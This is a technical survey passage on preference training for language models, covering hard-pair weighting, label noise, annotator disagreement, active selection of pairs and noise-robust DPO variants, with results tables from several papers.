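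Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often describe things that are not in the picture. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these hallucinations. Their main dataset has 180,000 pairs in which the rejected response was deliberately made bad, either by weakening the image or by having a language model insert errors. The label is right unless the rejected response happens to be correct, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge sometimes happens.

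Two existing models estimate the hardness of each pair. CLIP scores how well each response matches the image, and LLaVA gives the probability of each response. A pair counts as easier the more clearly the two models favour the preferred response. Each pair gets a multiplier k, which ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest, and its loss is −log σ(km).

Ma and colleagues put their weight in the same place in the loss, but give the larger values to the *hardest* questions. Both teams say their method emphasises hard examples, and both can be right because of the gradient factor, k σ(−km).

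| Model margin m | Gradient factor, k = 1 | Gradient factor, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |

A multiplier of 2 doubles a pair's influence at the start of training but reduces it once the margin passes about 0.9. The mathematics method therefore emphasizes hard questions early, while DA-DPO emphasizes easy pairs first and hard ones after the model has learned the easy ones. DA-DPO also gets some protection against wrong labels, because if CLIP and LLaVA both contradict a pair's label, the pair counts as hard and starts with less influence.

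The table shows the share of answers with hallucinations on a benchmark called AMBER, and accuracy on SEED-Bench, a test of general image understanding.

| Model | Measure | Before training | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Hallucinations | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | General accuracy | 66.1% | 57.8% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Hallucinations | 33.9% | 45.7% | 32.2% |
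| LLaVA-1.5 13B | General accuracy | 67.5% | 53.5% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Hallucinations | 70.4% | 59.0% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | General accuracy | 75.8% | 73.7% | 75.6% |

These gains over DPO are much larger than those in mathematics, but the weighting may not explain all of them. The average multiplier is about 1.5, which acts like raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 for the whole dataset and so keeps the model closer to its starting point. That alone could prevent some of the loss of general accuracy under DPO. Plain DPO with β = 0.3 would be a fairer comparison.

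DA-DPO also helped on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, reducing the hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark from 33.7% under DPO to 27.6%. On a second benchmark, MMHal, the rate rose slightly, from 57% to 59%.

Qiu and colleagues also trained with plain DPO on each quarter of the main dataset separately. When they sorted pairs by CLIP's scores, the hardest quarter led to the fewest hallucinated objects on one benchmark (41.3%, against 52.7% for the easiest). When they sorted by LLaVA's scores, the second-hardest quarter did better than the hardest, at 42.3% against 46.7%. They attribute this result to confusing pairs in the hardest quarter, such as those where the "rejected" answer is correct.

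#### Building harder questions

Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026), in *S2H-DPO*, leave the loss alone and write harder questions. Each question comes with several images, and there are three levels:

- Level 1 names the image to look at, as in "What is the color of the car in Image 2?"
- Level 2 asks the model to compare or combine named images, for instance by adding up the shapes in two of them.
- Level 3 asks about an image without saying which one it is, such as the one containing a peacock.

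Most of the labels are correct by construction. The program that draws the shapes also counts them, and questions about family relationships use existing records. At level 3, a captioning model writes both responses. It is given the target object for the preferred response, but only a general request to caption the images for the rejected one. Shukla and colleagues then discard the quarter of these pairs with the most similar responses, because the rejected caption may be correct by accident. The two responses are easy to tell apart even though the questions are hard.

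Training on all three levels of questions raised LLaVA-1.5's average score on three multi-image benchmarks from 43.7% to 49.0%. Training on level 2 alone reached 48.1% and level 3 alone 47.3%, while an earlier method that used only level 1 questions reached 47.1%. The hardest questions alone therefore did about as well as the easiest. The full mixture had three times as many pairs as the level 2 or level 3 set, which may explain some of its lead.

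Shukla and colleagues also tested the trained model on finding a named object among three to five images. Its accuracy was 31%, about 7 points higher than before training, but guessing would score about 26%.

### Rejected responses that score close to the best

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS* (short for Hard Preference Sampling), come closest to upweighting ordinary preference pairs with small rating gaps. They generated 100 responses to each prompt and scored them with a Skywork reward model. Their method trains the language model to prefer the best response over one of the others, which it draws with probability proportional to

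e^(γ × score)

During training, γ rises from −5 to 5. At γ = −5, a rejected response is about 148 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores a point higher. At γ = 5, this ratio is reversed. Training therefore starts with the worst responses and moves on to ones that score closer to the preferred response. Standard DPO, the baseline, always compares the best response with the worst.

The labels are less reliable here than in mathematics. Reward models disagreed with human labels on 21–37% of pairs in the studies mentioned earlier, and the rate is probably higher when two scores are nearly equal. Also, the second-best of 100 responses may be as good as the best.

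Zou and colleagues report their largest gain in reward margin, which measures how far training has moved the model towards preferred responses and away from rejected ones. On HH-RLHF, the margin rose from 0.35 with DPO to 2.72 with the new method. It barely changed with two other losses, IPO and SPPO. A larger margin doesn't mean better answers, and a second reward model scored the two methods' answers almost equally, at 0.431 for DPO and 0.430 for the new method.

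Other judges favored the new method over DPO. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, chose the new method's answers in 59% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and DPO's in 14%. Twenty people who rated answers to 30 prompts gave the new method an average of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82. Close pairs may therefore help when they are introduced gradually in training, but the evidence is mixed.

### Why these settings are favourable

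The contamination formula given earlier helps explain why emphasis can work in mathematics. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong and a model solves 55% of the questions, wrong keys cause only about 1% of the conflicts between its answers and the keys. If the model solves 99% of the questions, they cause 50%. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made a fair number of mistakes.

The model must also be able to learn from those mistakes. Llama-3-8B often could not produce any correct solution. In the Selective DPO experiments, larger models could learn from harder pairs than smaller models could.

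The emphasis was also mild, since neither Ma and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues multiply a margin by more than 2. By contrast, the loss that did worse than DPO in the FocalPO experiments gave 36 times as much weight to a pair with a margin of −2 as to one with a margin of +2. Of the two milder methods, one measures hardness by repeated attempts at the question and the other by outside models, rather than by the training loss on the pair.

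Ordinary chat data meets few of these conditions. It has no answer key, annotators disagree on many pairs, and a capable model may make fewer mistakes than the annotators.

### When the reference model favours the rejected response

Some researchers argue that DPO gives certain hard pairs too little weight. A pair can lose most of its weight while the model is still more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that such a pair gets no extra weight at the start either, because every pair begins with a weight of ½.

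*SimPO* (2024) proposes a loss without a reference model, in which a pair gets more weight when the model assigns more probability to the rejected response. In the earlier example, β = 0.1 and the rejected response starts with a log probability 20 higher than the preferred one. The comparison of weights below leaves out SimPO's other changes, such as averaging over the length of a response.

| Stage of training | Lead of the rejected response | DPO weight | Weight without a reference model |
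|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Halfway to a tie | 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Tie | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the reference model but adds a penalty to the loss while the trained model favours the rejected response. The penalty applies to a third response, which the reference model generates by always picking the most likely next word.

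The argument for giving hard pairs more weight is sound if the label is right, as it usually is in mathematics, but if the label is wrong, the reference model may favour the rejected response because that response is better. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) raises a similar objection to DPO's existing weights, though it describes them as beneficial when data are plentiful and well labelled.

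Length is another problem. Every extra word lowers a response's probability, so a reference model usually assigns a long preferred answer a lower probability than a short rejected one, whatever their quality. Giving such pairs more weight could simply teach the model to write longer answers.

### Why close pairs are the most informative to label

Let d be the difference between the scores of responses A and B, so that the Bradley-Terry probability of a label for A is p = σ(d). To see how much one label reveals about d, take the derivative of its log probability with respect to d. This is 1 − p for a label favouring A and −p for a label favouring B. Its average is zero, and its variance is

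p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The label's variance, p(1 − p), is also its Fisher information about the difference, so with n independent labels the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

A label on an evenly split pair (p = 0.5) provides 0.25 units of information, about 2.8 times the 0.09 from a label on a clear pair (p = 0.9). With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.20 for the evenly split pair and 0.33 for the clear one.

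The least predictable label is the most informative about the size of the score difference, which is what Fisher information concerns. But finding the winner of a close pair takes far more labels, because the difference is so small. The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed to put the estimate two standard errors from zero.

| Share preferring A | Information per label | Chance that one label favours B | Labels needed to identify the winner |
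|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 10% | 9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 25% | 18 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 40% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | no number is enough |

A label on a close pair is useful mainly because it helps the reward model score other pairs. The model scores all responses using the same features, so a precise estimate of the difference in score between two responses helps to estimate the differences between others.

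#### New labels and repeated labels

This argument applies only to new labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and the dataset has one label for the pair. That label has a 40% chance of favouring B. Counting it twice doubles its effect on training but leaves that chance at 40%. If 11 new annotators judge the pair instead, the chance that most of them favour B is about 25%.

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the dataset is large, minimising the ordinary unweighted loss gives the most precise estimates that the existing labels allow. Unequal weights make them less precise. For example, if 100 labels carry equal information about one score difference, doubling the weight of half of them raises the variance of the estimate by 11%. Extra weight on hard pairs can still help when the model is too simple or training stops early, but for reasons other than Fisher information.

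### Choosing which pairs to label

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use this idea to decide which pairs annotators should judge next, aiming to identify the better response in every pair with as few labels as possible. Earlier methods often choose the pair whose score difference is most uncertain, but Zhao and Jun point out that this wastes labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. For example, an estimated difference of 3 ± 2 is more uncertain than one of 0.2 ± 1, but only the second leaves the winner in doubt, because its range includes zero.

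Their simpler algorithm therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

width of the uncertainty − |estimated score difference|

where the width is measured from the estimate to one end of the range. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.8, so the second goes to an annotator.

The reduction in labels can be large. Zhao and Jun analyse an example with d unrelated pairs, one of which has a small score difference ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, choosing which pairs to label by uncertainty alone takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while their algorithm takes a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

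The algorithm was tested on HH-RLHF by training the final layer of a reward model on fixed features from a small Gemma model. Over 50 runs, the resulting reward model predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained with five other methods, including random selection. One of the five, which always selected the pair with the smallest estimated difference, lagged at first and then nearly caught up.

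Zhao and Jun tested a more elaborate version of their method on artificial data, and asking only about near-ties did worst of all. The 40 close pairs had almost the same features, so labels on them revealed little about the other 60. Closeness alone was a poor guide to which pairs to label, even though the labels contained no careless errors or conflicting values, only the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

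The theory also assumes that one set of scores describes all annotators and that each new label for a pair is independent. When annotators disagree about a pair, more labels will show only which response most people prefer.

#### Random choice as a competitor

Choosing pairs carefully may matter less when a language model generates new responses throughout training. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* with online DPO, in which the current model writes the responses and a judge labels them during training. They compared random selection with a method that first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most varied, and then the pairs with the largest absolute margins. Because this method favors large margins, the experiment tests active selection but not the selection of near-ties.

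Oh and colleagues tested active selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random sampling, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They suggest that responses from the current model are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

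Active selection sometimes made training more stable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused judge, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under random selection, with very large differences between runs, but hardly changed under active selection. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

The cost comparison also depends on who supplies the labels. All the judges in this experiment were models, so labels were cheap and the extra computing time was hard to justify. It would be easier to justify if each label took an hour of a doctor's time.

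## Does emphasis on hard pairs protect minority values?

A model trained on all annotators' labels together mostly learns what the majority prefers, so labels from people with other values have high loss. Dropping high-loss pairs can therefore erase a minority's values from the data. Upweighting them keeps those values in, but gives the same extra weight to annotators' mistakes.

As the discussion of ROPO showed, loss alone cannot separate sincere minority labels from mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each label one of 1,000 similar pairs, in which one response refuses a request and the other helps. On reflection, 900 of them would prefer the refusal and 100 would prefer the help, but everyone has a 10% chance of marking the wrong response. About 180 labels will favour helping, and about half of those will be mistakes.

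Knowing who gave each label helps. Among the 100 people who want the model to help, 90 labels favour helping, so mistakes are the exception within that group.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Worst-group training divides the pairs into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over π of [ max over g of L(π, D_g) ]

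Here π is the language model, D_g is the set of pairs from group g, and L is a loss such as DPO's, averaged over the set. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, turn this into a training method. Each group has a weight α_g, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats four steps:

- Draw a random pair from the dataset.
- Multiply the weight of its group by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where N is the number of pairs in the dataset, N_g is the number in the group, and η controls how fast the weights change.
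- Rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
- Update the model on the pair, with the gradient multiplied by α_g × N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g stops large groups from dominating just because they supply more pairs. A group gains weight as long as its loss is higher than the others'. Within a group, the weight does not depend on which response a label favours, so it does not help the group's minority labels against its majority.

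The method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. Without the name, the model has to use the same probabilities for every group. Suppose everyone in a group with 90% of the pairs prefers A, and everyone in the other group prefers B. Ordinary training gives A a probability of 0.9. Worst-group training gives it 0.5, whatever the sizes of the groups, because any other value raises one group's loss.

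Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. The groups were people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions each. The preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. The team trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls each margin towards a fixed target. Over five runs, the worst-group version of IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO on the country where the model did worst. It also narrowed the gap between that country and the one where the model did best. The worst-group version gave the most weight to two countries on which the model had done badly before preference training.

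This shows that worst-group training can help a neglected group when the groups are known. But each label came from a whole country's survey results, so one person's mistake could hardly affect it. The experiment also ignored minorities within countries. If 55% of people in a country chose one answer and 45% chose another, the second answer could become the rejected response.

#### A group can have high loss for other reasons

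Worst-group training treats high loss as a sign that the model has learned a group's preferences poorly, but loss also stays high when the group's labels are inconsistent. Suppose one group splits 90/10 on a typical pair and another splits 60/40. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.33 on the first group and 0.67 on the second, so the second keeps gaining weight. The objective then doesn't penalise a model for giving the first group's favourite a probability as low as about 0.52, although 90% of the group prefers it. This happens whether the 60/40 split comes from values or from careless labelling.

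Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they describe a version that balances average performance against performance on the worst-off group. They also found little benefit when groups were similar in size and difficulty.

### Guessing the neglected group from the model's errors

Most preference datasets do not record which group an annotator belongs to. Some methods try to infer neglected groups from a model's mistakes. The best known, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021), trains a model briefly, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples repeated λ times. In the earlier calculation, this same weighting reversed a 90/10 majority once λ passed 9.

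A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. An ordinary model learns to rely on the background, so it often misclassifies waterbirds against land. The misclassified pictures go on the list of errors, and the second model learns from them.

On two image and two text datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16 points, while overall accuracy fell by 4. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, the worst-group method from which Ramesh and colleagues developed theirs. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues still needed group labels on a small validation set to choose λ and the length of the first stage.

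*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) later compared worst-group accuracy on datasets including CelebA and CivilComments. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. CivilComments contains online comments that people have marked as toxic or not.

| Method | How it finds the neglected group | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
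| CVaR DRO | highest current losses | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Just Train Twice | an earlier model's errors | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Group DRO | group labels | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

These results are encouraging, but Waterbirds is a poor model of a conflict of values. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, so one rule can classify every picture correctly. The neglected examples are like preference pairs that are difficult but correctly labelled. When two groups want opposite responses to the same prompt, no single response satisfies both, and giving one group's preferences more weight makes the model serve the other group less well.

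#### What happens when labels are wrong

The list of errors also contains mislabelled examples. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) points out that Just Train Twice amplifies these mislabelled examples, and proposes removing outliers from the list first. This could also remove members of a small group if they look unlike the other examples.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tested Just Train Twice on an artificial dataset with noisy labels and found that it mainly upweighted mislabelled points. The second model memorised those points, gave the real minority no extra weight, and still relied on the misleading feature. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Just Train Twice performed about as well as the paper's own method with the original labels, but much worse with added label noise.

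That method uses a second network to choose the weights and limits how complex that network's rule can be. The network can pick out pictures of waterbirds on land, because they share a background, but not random labelling errors, which have nothing in common. The same approach might identify annotators who consistently prefer short answers, but it would also identify annotators who share a misconception, since their errors follow a pattern too.

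Two other papers measured how quickly performance falls as label noise rises. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested Group DRO. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, tested three methods that retrain only a model's final layer. One gives known groups fixed weights based on their size. RAD gives more weight to examples that a deliberately simple model misclassifies, and SELF trains only on the misclassified examples with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

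| Dataset | Method | Groups | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | known | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | Fixed group weights | known | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds | RAD | from errors | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds | SELF | from errors | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | known | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
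| CelebA | Fixed group weights | known | 86.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Fixed group weights | known | 80.3% | 80.0% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | RAD | from errors | 81.0% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 54.4% |

SELF is the most extreme form of emphasis, and 10% noise was enough to make it misclassify nearly every picture in the worst group. Stromberg and colleagues explain that mislabelled examples from the majority groups then make up most of the list of errors. Training on those examples alone teaches the model the opposite of the right answer.

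Group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds, barely better than guessing, even though it was given the groups. Jo and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on loss. The fixed weights, which ignore loss, held up much better. But the comparison is not fair, because Stromberg and colleagues started from a model trained on correct labels and retrained it on data in which background no longer predicted the kind of bird.

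The collapse of Group DRO may also overstate the danger for preference training. The groups in Waterbirds are combinations of label and background, so if they are derived from noisy labels, a mislabeled picture goes into the wrong group. With 3,500 landbirds on land, 50 waterbirds on land, and 10% of labels flipped, the "waterbird on land" group would contain 350 landbirds and 45 waterbirds. When groups are defined by annotator, one group's errors cannot move into another, because an error changes the label but not who gave it.

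All of these tasks except CivilComments use images, and none involves preference pairs. On CivilComments, RAD lost only 4 points at 20% noise, so it may take more noise to cause damage in text.

Jo and colleagues' own method kept 85.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise. It gives more weight to training images that resemble a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. To apply it to value-laden pairs, people would first have to agree on the correct labels.

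### Is a 2–1 vote a difference in values or a slip?

None of these methods shows whether a minority label expresses a value. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines this question using HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that led to their choice.

The annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%) had votes only for "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues argue that people have different thresholds for hatred, and that a majority vote discards the views of those who are outvoted. But the statistical test they cite shows only that disagreement rates differ between the three labels, not that disputes are disproportionately common between "hateful" and "offensive". In the other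 57% of disputed posts, at least one annotator thought the post was normal, which is arguably a deeper disagreement.

They trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, on the dataset. The first learned the majority label, the second learned the share of votes for each label, and the third learned to predict the labels of 106 individual annotators and then averaged its predictions.

| Measure | Majority label | Vote shares | Individual annotators |
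|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, hateful/offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method cannot repair the labels. However, low accuracy on disputed posts is partly unavoidable. If 60% of all annotators would call a post hateful and three annotators split 2–1, there is a 40% chance that the majority chose "offensive". Even a model that predicted this 60–40 split exactly would match the majority vote on such posts only 60% of the time. The confidence figures are better evidence of harm. The model trained on majority labels gave its mistakes much higher confidence than the other two models did, and its users would have little warning that people disagree.

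The highlighted words provide some evidence against carelessness. When two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% of the time more than half of the words highlighted by either were highlighted by both. Their average overlap was about the same as between annotators who chose the same label. This makes it unlikely that most dissenters had failed to read the post, though they could still have misunderstood the definitions or clicked the wrong button.

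Muhumuza and colleagues accept that with three annotators, a 2–1 split could be one person's mistake. As with the agreement rates discussed earlier, we can't tell a mistake from a sincere view by the votes alone. With two labels, 27% of posts would split 2–1 whether each annotator had a 10% chance of choosing the wrong label by mistake or 10% of annotators sincerely held the minority view.

### When people contradict themselves

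Asking the same person again can help distinguish settled views from slips, which people usually should not repeat. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded preferences fail this test. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

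In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated from 1 to 100, researchers found 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference. For instance, one annotator rated a simple reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of these, an annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases and depend on how the researchers interpreted each one.

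In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

#### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

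This analysis did not use repeated questions. It grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each annotator

variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of their ratings chosen at random

The filter classes annotators with a high ratio as inconsistent. But someone who judges privacy requests case by case, rating some 10 and others 90, can have a high ratio even if they would give the same ratings again, while someone who rates nearly every privacy request 80 will have a low one. The filter may therefore remove people who think context matters and keep those who object to a whole subject, which would favor one side in a dispute over values. That would also explain why the remaining annotators were stricter.

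Using fewer annotators can change verdicts by itself. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the discarded judgements were meaningless.

The repeated ratings in PRISM are stronger evidence of instability, but they cannot show whether two consistent people are answering the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency check, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values, although better instructions might remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve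 a reward model.

### When both responses are acceptable

A preference label can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three raters per prompt marked each of its three answers as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best.

For 79% of prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority of raters. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner discards answers that make sense from another point of view. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia.

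The 79% figure doesn't show that different groups accepted different answers. Raters accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The raters' written reasons are more informative. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, all three raters accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

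The study did not train a reward model, which would score all three answers instead of keeping only the winner. Its main lesson for preference pairs is that a label for A over B does not mean B is unacceptable. When B is acceptable, the pair may still have a small rating gap or a high loss without involving an error or a conflict of values. Giving that pair extra weight would train the model more strongly to avoid an answer most people would accept.

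### Keeping disagreement without keeping noise

Muhumuza et al. and Chua et al. treat disagreement as information that training should preserve, while Ghafouri et al. warn that some of it reflects no preference. These positions are compatible because they apply to different labels. A model that ignores minority answers people give consistently misrepresents what people want. But when someone rates the same greeting 10 and then 100, the difference doesn't reflect a view that training should protect.

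Weighting by loss serves neither aim. Suppose 1,000 people each label one of 1,000 similar pairs. 700 firmly prefer A, 100 firmly prefer B, and 200 have no view and choose at random. About 800 labels are then for A and 200 (20%) for B, although 12.5% of the people with a settled view prefer B.

| Training method | Share of the weight for B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20% |
| Dropping the 200 pairs with the highest loss | 0% |
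| Tripling the weight of labels the model contradicts | 43% |

Dropping the hard pairs removes the labels of everyone who firmly prefers B but keeps about 100 random labels for A. Tripling the hard pairs' weight makes B look more than three times as popular as it is among people with a settled view, partly because it also triples the weight of about 100 random labels for B. Ordinary training comes closest to the settled views, although the random labels still shift its result towards an even split.

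## How can wrong, contested and difficult pairs be told apart and weighted differently?

Loss alone cannot distinguish wrong, contested and difficult pairs, so any remedy needs other information. The easiest to obtain is an assumed noise rate for the whole dataset. Other methods estimate a flip probability for each pair, use the annotators' identities, or compare the labels with data the trainer trusts. Collecting new labels is the most expensive option, but it provides the most information.

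Suppose 1,000 similar pairs have one label each and no mistakes, and 60% of annotators sincerely prefer A while 40% prefer B. An accurate model gives A a probability of 0.6. Most of the methods below assume that every pair has one true answer, and several of them push that probability to 1.

### With only an assumed noise rate

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. It assumes that annotators flipped a share ε of the labels, and mixes the loss on each label with the loss on the opposite label:

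cDPO loss = (1 − ε)(−log p) + ε(−log(1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model gives to the label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased. Their own version, rDPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε)(−log p) − ε(−log(1 − p)) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model favours the correct response by a margin of 2. The losses are then:

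| Label | How often | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.54 |
| Flipped | 20% | 2.13 | 1.73 | 2.79 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

The average rDPO loss is 0.13, exactly what DPO would give if every label were correct.

cDPO subtracts ε from the DPO gradient factor, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third when ε = 0.2. At that ε and a margin of −2, the factors are 0.68 for cDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 1.21 for rDPO. rDPO therefore has a larger gradient factor than DPO for every label, including the wrong ones.

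This weighting is right on average because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Take ten similar pairs, eight with correct labels and two with flipped ones, and let p be the probability of the correct response. The correct labels pull with a total strength of 8(1 − p + ⅓), and the flipped ones pull the other way with 2(p + ⅓). The difference is 10(1 − p), which equals the pull of ten correct labels under DPO.

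This works only when the model treats many pairs alike, because nothing cancels the extra push on an isolated pair. The rDPO factor never falls below one third and the loss has no lower limit, so a model that can memorise the pair will keep widening the margin. cDPO stops widening the margin at p = 0.8 and narrows it if p goes higher.

#### How much noise costs

Chowdhury and colleagues also proved how well an rDPO-trained model generalises. For a model that trains only a final layer on fixed features, and with varied enough data, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

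√κ / [γβ(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n)

where n is the number of labels, d is the number of trained parameters, and γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid on the data. The term κ is large if the reference model rarely produces some kinds of response. To reach the same guarantee as with clean labels, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, which is 2.8 times at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%.

The rDPO proof assumes that labels are flipped at random at a known rate. For networks that train all their layers, the bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data. The proof also does not cover how plain DPO performs on the same noisy labels, so it does not prove that rDPO is better.

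The experiments suggest that rDPO can reduce the harm from wrong labels, at least where every pair has a clear winner. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and kept only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1. With 40% of labels flipped, the average sentiment score was 0.99 out of 1 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO.

#### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid setting a noise rate. Their loss, Dr. DPO, averages the probabilities of the labels before taking the logarithm:

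Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log [ average of p^(1/β′) ]

This multiplies each pair's DPO gradient factor by p^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. With the default β′ of 1, the weight is proportional to p(1 − p), so a pair at a margin of −2 gets the same weight as one at +2, whereas under DPO the pair at −2 gets seven times as much. A smaller β′ reduces the relative weight of low-probability pairs further. For two pairs with log probabilities of −0.1 and −1.0, the multipliers are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, but 2.0 and almost zero at β′ = 0.1.

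Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimisation, the family of methods that includes worst-group training. Wu and colleagues also describe their weights as a worst case, but their formula gives the weights that make the labels look most probable, which is the opposite of what worst-group training does.

They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with random flips and measured how often its implicit rewards ranked test pairs as labelled:

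| Flipped labels | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

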